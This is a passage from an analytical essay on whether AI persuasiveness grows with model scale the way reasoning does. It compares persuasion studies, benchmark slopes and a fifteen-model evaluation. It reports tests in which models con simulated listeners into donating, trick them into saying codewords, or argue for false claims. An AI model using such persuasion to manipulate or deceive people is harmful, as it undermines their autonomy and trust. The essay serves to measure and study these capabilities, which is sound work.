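The AI's effect was about three times the canvassers', a larger ratio than in the contests on political opinions. If both had been close to a limit on how far listeners can be persuaded, their results should have been similar. The money was a small bonus that people had only just received, so the experiment can't show how well the AI would do when more is at stake. Typing to strangers may also suit canvassers less well than their usual work.

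### How high a ceiling would have to be

The 2024 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 12 pp for static messages. The 13.9 pp in the contests came from conversations, so it is consistent with that ceiling. The best combination of methods in the 2025 conversation study reached 15.9 pp. The value of L therefore depends on the format, and a flat curve for static messages can't show how far people will move in general.

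The 2025 results for people who initially disagreed fit a fixed limit even less well. For them, the best combination had an effect of 26.1 pp in the published article by Hackenburg and colleagues, or 26.5 pp in their preprint. Better methods raised the effect by about 70% over the average condition, both for this group and for participants as a whole. If people who disagreed had been close to their limit, better methods should have raised the effect less for them than for participants as a whole.

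The scale also left plenty of room for larger shifts. People who start at an average of 50 could move by up to 50 points, and 15.9 points is about a third of that. If opponents start at an average of 25, they could move by up to 75 points, and 26.1 is again about a third.

In the 2026 contests, the AI's advantage over people was smaller among listeners who already agreed with the position. The agreement scale alone could produce this pattern, so it may not be evidence of a limit in listeners. If an AI moved every listener 28% of the way towards full agreement and a debater moved them 17% of the way, the AI's advantage would be 11% of the remaining distance, which is shorter for listeners who already agree.

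| Starting agreement | Gain with the AI (points) | Gain with the debater (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22.4 | 13.6 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 14.0 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| 80 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 |

In this example, the AI is equally superior at every starting point, but its measured advantage is four times as large for people who start at 20 as for those who start at 80. Researchers looking for a psychological limit therefore have to study people who are not already near the top of the scale.

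Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of listeners who initially opposed the position supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the different groups of human persuaders. Of the 52% who still didn't support it after talking with the AI, some may have moved part of the way, while others may be impossible to persuade on that issue. If many people can't be persuaded, the average effect has a limit even if everyone else could move much further.

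The best remaining evidence for a general ceiling is that the AI's effect of 13.9 pp in the 2026 contests was no higher than the 15.9 pp from 2025, although most of the models were newer. This evidence is weak because the 2025 estimate is for the best combination of methods, while the 2026 figure is an average over several models all given the same kind of instruction. The studies also used different issues and control conversations.

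### How much of the effect lasts

One month after the first experiment in their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues waited much longer to follow up on the 2026 contests. In September 2026, they questioned 2,782 listeners from the first three experiments again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The table includes only the conversations of listeners who came back, and gives 95% intervals for the later effects.

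| Persuader | Effect immediately afterwards (pp) | Effect after 5 to 10 months (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| People | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 percentage points to 1.5. When listeners from the fourth experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, the team detected no effect of the earlier conversation on how much they donated.

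Together, the two studies suggest that listeners lose most of the effect early and keep a small part of it for much longer. If listeners had kept losing 60% of what was left every month, the 12.9 pp effect would have fallen below 0.1 pp within six months. But the studies differ in their models, issues and participants, so they can't establish the shape of the decline.

The part of the effect that lasted helps show whether people changed their minds or just gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that polite or careless answers should not produce an effect that lasts for months.

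They also note that the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as people did, 14% compared with 5%. If its long messages had worked by overwhelming listeners before they could think, its effects should have faded faster. This argument is less secure, because the intervals for both groups are compatible with keeping a quarter of the effect and the team hadn't preregistered the follow-up. However, the AI's lead held up when the researchers adjusted for differences in who returned for the follow-up.

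A limit on retention makes greater persuasiveness less useful, even if there is no limit on belief change. At the AI's rate of retention, the 2.6 pp gained by doubling the number of claims would shrink to about 0.4 pp after ten months. Repeated conversations might keep opinions from drifting back, or add to the change each time, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Attention outside a paid survey

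Participants in the 2025 conversation study stayed for seven turns on average, although they needed only two to be paid. This suggests that they found the conversations interesting, but they had already signed up for a paid study. Hackenburg and colleagues cite preliminary work by Chen and colleagues (2025) suggesting that long, information-dense conversations may be the hardest kind to achieve outside a paid study.

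People might also start to ignore arguments they recognise as coming from AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note little evidence of this so far, since labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive. They expect identity checks on online platforms to be another obstacle, because these could keep AIs from reaching people.

They also cite research by Ben Tappin, a co-author of the 2025 study, which found that online content varies much more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each of them, so reach can matter more for mass persuasion.

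In a hypothetical example, a campaign offers voters a conversation with an AI, and 2% accept. If the AI moves them by 13.9 pp and nobody else changes their mind, average agreement among all voters rises by 0.28 pp. A model with ten times the compute would add 1.59 pp per conversation, according to the 2025 study's forecast, which is 0.03 pp across all voters. Getting another 2% of voters to accept would add 0.28 pp, about nine times as much.

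## Whether the two curves can be compared

With each tenfold increase in model size, scores on METER's counterfactual questions rise by about seven times as many points as the persuasive effect of static messages. However, a point measures something different on each scale. When each slope is divided by its study's average result, the two are close. Comparing the same models on both kinds of test avoids some of these difficulties, but few studies make that possible.

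### Diminishing returns in reasoning

Persuasion shows diminishing returns, and so do reasoning scores when plotted against parameter count on a linear axis. The table shows this for the Qwen3 models that Li and colleagues tested on METER, their multiple-choice test of causal questions about short passages.

| Parameters (billions) | Counterfactual accuracy (%) | Gain over the row above | Gain per added billion parameters |
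|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25.9 | – | – |
| 4 | 43.3 | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 51.4 | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| 14 | 52.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 32 | 61.1 | 9.1 | 0.5 |

An extra billion parameters raised the score ten times as much in the first step as in the last. On a logarithmic axis, however, the scores lie roughly on a straight line, rising by about 20 points per tenfold increase in size, whether the increase starts at 0.6 or 4 billion parameters. If that trend continued, a model would need nearly a trillion parameters, about 30 times as many as Qwen3-32B, to match the human score of 91%.

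Raw training compute gives the same shape if every model trains on the same amount of text, because compute is then proportional to model size. Inference compute also gives the same shape, at least on the competition problems Ord plotted.

Progress in reasoning looks different from progress in persuasion partly because many charts plot reasoning against release date instead of compute. If developers quadruple training compute every year, a logarithmic curve rises by the same amount each year, so a chart by date doesn't show the diminishing returns. At the conversation study's slope of 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in compute, persuasion would rise by a steady 0.96 pp a year. Studies of persuasion and scale mostly plot their results against model size or compute, which shows that each gain takes a larger increase than the last.

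### The slopes in raw points

Qwen3-32B has 53.3 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B and scored 35.2 points higher on counterfactual questions. That is a gain of 20.4 points per tenfold increase in size (35.2 / log₁₀ 53.3). The static-message study found a gain of 2.9 percentage points per tenfold increase.

The comparison depends heavily on which reasoning questions go into it.

| Measure | Sizes compared | Gain per tenfold increase in size (points) |
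|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect, static messages | 70 million to an assumed 300 billion | 2.9 |
| METER, intervention | 0.6 to 32 billion | 23.3 |
| METER, counterfactual | 0.6 to 32 billion | 20.4 |
| METER, causal discovery | 0.6 to 32 billion | 13.2 |
| METER, causal discovery | 4 to 32 billion | 0.3 |

Persuasion improves about ten times as fast as causal discovery does above 4 billion parameters. But these causal discovery questions are a poor example of reasoning, because a model only has to find a cause stated in the passage. Using counterfactual questions instead also affects the comparison, because they leave much more room for larger models to improve.

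The slope also depends on the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step but gave them no worked examples, the counterfactual slope rose to 24.2 points, mostly because the smallest model got worse. Its accuracy fell from 25.9% to 21.0%, almost exactly chance, while the largest model gained less than 2 points. A slope can therefore be steeper because small models can't follow a method, even if large models haven't improved much.

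### What a point means on each scale

A 20-point gain on METER means a model answers 20 more questions in every hundred correctly. A 2.9 pp gain in persuasive effect means the average reader ends up 2.9 points further along an agreement scale. One gain can't be converted into the other. Their baselines also differ, since a model that guesses scores 20% on METER, while a message that doesn't change readers' views has an effect of zero.

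Dividing each slope by something measured on its own scale removes the units. The result depends on the divisor.

| How the slope is expressed, per tenfold increase in size | Static messages | METER counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Raw points | 2.9 | 20.4 |
| Share of the average result | 50% | 44% |
| Share of the average result above chance | 50% | 76% |
| Share of the room left below 100 | 7% | 38% |
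| Share of the room left below an assumed practical maximum | 47% | 46% |

The static messages had an average effect of 5.77 pp, and the five Qwen3 models had an average counterfactual score of 46.7%. Relative to these averages, persuasion improved slightly faster than reasoning. If the 20% expected from guessing is subtracted from the average score, reasoning improved about one and a half times as fast as persuasion. The persuasion slope is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 26% to 75% of the average effect.

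The gap is clearer in conversations. Among models with identical post-training, Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of 1.83 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, about 25% of the 7.3-point baseline for their open models. Even so, the gap is about twofold or threefold, far smaller than in the raw comparison.

Comparing each curve's growth with the room it has left to grow gives two opposite answers. If the control group averages 50 on the agreement scale, the average message brings readers to about 56, which is 44 points short of the maximum. A tenfold increase in model size covers 7% of that distance, compared with 38% of the distance to a perfect score on METER, so persuasion grows much more slowly on this measure.

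No message makes every reader agree completely, so 100 may be the wrong end point. The last row of the table instead uses the log-logistic curve's estimated ceiling of about 12 percentage points for static messages and the human score of 91% for METER. The two slopes then match almost exactly. This comparison isn't evidence of a limit on how far people can be persuaded, because it assumes one. It does show how much persuasion's apparently slow growth depends on where that limit is.

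### Scores that flatten near the top

An accuracy score can't exceed 100%, so equal improvements in a model raise the score less and less as it nears that limit. Suppose each tenfold increase in size triples a model's odds of answering correctly. A model that starts at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) rises to 75% (3 to 1), then 90% (9 to 1), then 96% (27 to 1), which are gains of 25, 15 and 6 points.

The agreement scale also has a maximum, but average ratings in the persuasion studies are usually far below it. The maximum has more effect on individual listeners. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports the contests with expert persuaders, estimates that the AI's advantage over people was 8.7 pp for listeners at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 pp for those at the 75th, who had less room to increase their agreement.

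A flat curve has a different explanation on each scale. Scores on a mathematics test tend to level off at 97% because few questions are left to get right. An average persuasive effect of 10 percentage points is far below the top of its scale, so any flattening must come from the listeners, the models or the design of the experiment.

### Pass-or-fail scoring

Most reasoning tests give no credit for a partly correct solution, which can make gradual improvement look sudden. If a problem has ten steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves it in 0.6% of attempts. At 70% per step, it succeeds in 3% of attempts, at 80% in 11%, and at 90% in 35%. Accuracy per step rises by 10 percentage points each time, but the test score barely rises at first and then climbs rapidly.

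Persuasion experiments average everyone's change in opinion, so a reader who moves from 40 to 43 adds to the effect without switching sides. If researchers counted only people who crossed 50, from opposition to support, persuasion could show jumps too. With every opponent starting at 40, increasing a message's effect from 9 points to 11 would raise the share converted from zero to 100%. Real opponents start at different points, which would smooth out the jump, but the example shows how much can depend on the scoring rule.

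METER counts each question as right or wrong, but its questions are short and have five options, so it probably exaggerates the suddenness of progress less than competition mathematics does. The contrast with persuasion is probably strongest for long problems where a model submits only a final answer or a complete proof.

### Harder tests but similar listeners

When models saturate a reasoning test, researchers write a harder one. The best models could solve few of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 when it appeared in July 2025, and 14 months later GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of them. At any given time, scores are likely to be rising steeply on some test, partly because researchers chose its difficulty so that they would. An observer who follows only the newest tests will therefore see steep gains repeatedly.

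Persuasion researchers can't replace their listeners each year with ones who are harder to persuade. They recruit from similar online panels and ask participants to rate their agreement on the same 0 to 100 scale. They can make the task harder, for example by studying only people who start out opposed, asking participants to donate money, or measuring opinions again months later. The 2026 contests measured donations and later opinions, but the studies that compared models of different sizes relied mainly on average opinions right after the persuasion attempt.

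Comparing the two curves fairly over time would require reasoning questions that stay as constant as the listeners. METER keeps the questions constant within the Qwen3 family, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to do the same across generations of models. No equivalent index exists for persuasion.

### Noise in persuasion scores

METER has 4,145 questions of each type, so the standard error of a model's accuracy is less than one point. Persuasion scores are less precise. With 350 readers whose opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of a model's average is 1.3 points.

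Noise in the measured persuasive effects doesn't bias the slope of a fitted line, but it weakens correlations across models. Suppose the models' true effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 pp and depend entirely on reasoning ability. The correlation in the data would then be about 0.75 instead of 1, because the measured effects contain almost as much noise as signal. A modest correlation between persuasion and reasoning may therefore understate how closely the two abilities are related.

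### What capability divergence predicts

If persuasion and reasoning are separate abilities, models should rank differently on tests of each, and training should sometimes improve one without the other. If both come from a single general ability, models that reason better should also persuade better, as long as listeners' views can still be changed.

Among the leading models in the 2025 conversation study, persuasion fell as estimated compute rose.

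| Model | Estimated training compute (GPT-4o = 1) | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 | 12.2 | 9.05 |

Compute and reasoning ability are different, but GPT-4.5 had also clearly outscored an earlier version of GPT-4o in mathematics and science. GPT-4.5 was less persuasive than GPT-4o, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). A limit on how far listeners can be persuaded wouldn't explain the difference well either, since it should bring the models' effects closer together, not make the stronger reasoner less persuasive.

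Three models are too few to establish a general pattern, though. If persuasion were unrelated to compute, this reversed order would still occur by chance one time in six. Their developers also post-trained them differently, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, at 8.62 pp, was less persuasive than all three.

### The six models in the 2026 contests

The contests with human experts used six AI models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. The headline effect of 13.9 pp is an average across models. Hackenburg and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.6 for the donation experiment because, they say, it was consistently the best performer. In *Import AI 462*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) ranks the two Claude models above the other four. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

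This order matches general capability only loosely. GPT-5.4 is newer than Claude Opus 4.1 and far ahead of GPT-4o on any broad measure. Even the earlier GPT-5 far outscored GPT-4.5, which had outscored GPT-4o. If persuasion followed capability closely, GPT-5.4 should have been clearly more persuasive than GPT-4o and at least as persuasive as Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Opus 4.6, however, was among the most capable models in the contests as well as the most persuasive.

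Comparing models across the contests has other problems. Some experiments left out some of the models, so the models didn't all face the same listeners. All the models were given the same kind of instruction to concentrate on facts, which may suit some better than others. With only six models, even a rank correlation of 0.8 between persuasion and capability would not be statistically significant.

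Two survey experiments with 19,145 participants also found that persuasiveness varied by developer. They compared seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3, Grok 4 and two versions of Claude Sonnet. The Claude models were consistently more persuasive than those of the other three companies, and Grok 4 was the least persuasive. The benefit of telling a model to use information varied greatly between models. A company's post-training could produce such differences without making its models better or worse at reasoning.

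### Fifteen models on nine persuasion tests

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) reports a larger comparison. Fifteen models, ranging from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, took nine published persuasion tests, and the results were compared with a capability score. That score averages a model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

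In seven of the nine tests, the listener was another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, instead of a person. The other two tests scored the persuasive text itself, one with a language model as judge and the other with a program trained on human judgements.

The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. They left one unreliable test out of this analysis. The table shows how closely each of the other eight followed capability.

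| Persuasion test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Change a simulated listener's stance on a debatable claim | 0.90 |
| Write a justification for one side of a debate | 0.65 |
| Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite a text to make it more persuasive | 0.58 |
| Trick a listener into saying a codeword | 0.58 |
| Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | 0.50 |
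| Con a listener into donating money | −0.04 |
| Convince a listener of a false factual claim | −0.57 |

With fifteen models, a random ordering gives a correlation between −0.52 and 0.52 about 95% of the time. The correlations for five tests were above that range, and one was below it. More capable models were therefore generally better at honest persuasion, which is evidence against a complete separation between persuasion and general ability. It is less clear that reasoning is the common factor, because most of the tests correlated about as strongly with instruction following as with MMLU-Pro. The common factor could instead be task completion, the explanation proposed for static messages.

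The correlation was negative because capable models often declined to argue for something untrue in the false-claim test. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead of supporting it in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the false claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. Counting only the paragraphs that supported the claim raised the test's average correlation with the other seven from −0.26 to 0.38. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to play the codeword game and scored zero.

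A model can therefore score low on persuasion because it refuses the task, even if it is able to persuade. Developers often train their models not to deceive people, and the resulting refusals could make persuasion seem to lag behind reasoning among the newest models. Refusals probably don't explain the flat results for static messages, since the two commercial models tested there complied with every request.

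### Agreement at the bottom of the range

The eight tests often ranked the models differently. The average correlation between tests was only 0.25, or 0.29 after correcting for measurement noise. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten models, most of them smaller, that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran on their own computers, and 0.00 among the five frontier models. Most of the tests placed the smallest models near the bottom but put the strongest ones in different orders.

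This resembles the results with human readers, where the clearest differences were between models that could write a usable message and models that couldn't. A positive correlation across a wide range of sizes can result mainly from that difference. If so, it is weak evidence about whether further improving a leading model's reasoning would make it more persuasive.

The disagreement also makes it harder to treat "persuasive skill" as a single ability. When the researchers removed the influence of capability from the rankings, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.25 to 0.15. The correlation between two tests of honest persuasion, one on debatable claims and one on eating less meat, fell from 0.56 to −0.01. Their rankings seem to have been similar because general capability raised scores on both, not because both measured a separate talent for persuasion. Dementaviciute and colleagues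 also cite Zaman and colleagues (2026), who tested six models for manipulation in six settings and found almost no correlation between the rankings from each setting.

A capability index for persuasion would be hard to build for the same reason. Combining tests into one score makes most sense when the tests broadly agree on which models are better.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o also persuaded another simulated listener, Llama-3.1-8B, more than smaller models did. DeepSeek-R1 moved it by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale in the static setting and by 1.27 points in the dynamic one, more than five times as far. With human listeners, a conversation was only about one and a half times as persuasive as a static message. Using a simulated listener evidently exaggerated this difference, and it may have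 exaggerated the effect of size too.

The choice of capability score also matters. *CogManip* (2026) compares 12 models' scores on the Arena Leaderboard with their tendency to manipulate. Arena users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The resulting scores summarise performance on many kinds of request, but they also measure how well a model's writing appeals to people, so they are likely to be more closely related to persuasion than mathematics test scores are, even if persuasion and reasoning are separate abilities.

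### How far the evidence supports divergence

Persuasion rises with model size when post-training is the same, and small models do badly at both persuasion and reasoning. These results don't fit a strict version of capability divergence, in which persuasion is unrelated to general ability. In early work on human opinions, Anthropic also found that persuasiveness rose with each generation of its models up to Claude 3, among both its compact and its most capable models.

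The evidence better fits a weaker version, in which a model needs some general ability before it can persuade at all, but other things matter more beyond that point. GPT-4.5's results fit this, as does Dementaviciute and colleagues' finding that persuasion tests agree on the weakest models but not on the strongest.

Training and measurement could also explain these findings. If developers had trained their leading models for persuasion as intensively as for mathematics, the two abilities might have risen together. The disagreement among persuasion tests could also hide a real relationship, because a model can do well on one test and badly on another for reasons unrelated to its skill, such as a refusal or the simulated listener's tastes.

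If the two abilities diverge, each should also be able to improve without the other. The evidence supports half of this prediction, that persuasion can improve without an improvement in the underlying model's reasoning. The persuasion reward model made open models more persuasive without changing their parameters, so the same models, tested on METER without the reward model, would have scored no better than before.

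The other half would require a model whose reasoning improves while its effect on people stays the same. The two versions of Qwen3-Next would be good candidates, because they are the same size and the one with reasoning training did better on METER's counterfactual questions. If 2,000 people talked with each version and changes in opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the difference in persuasion would be about ±1.2 points, small enough to detect an effect as large as that of a tenfold increase in compute.
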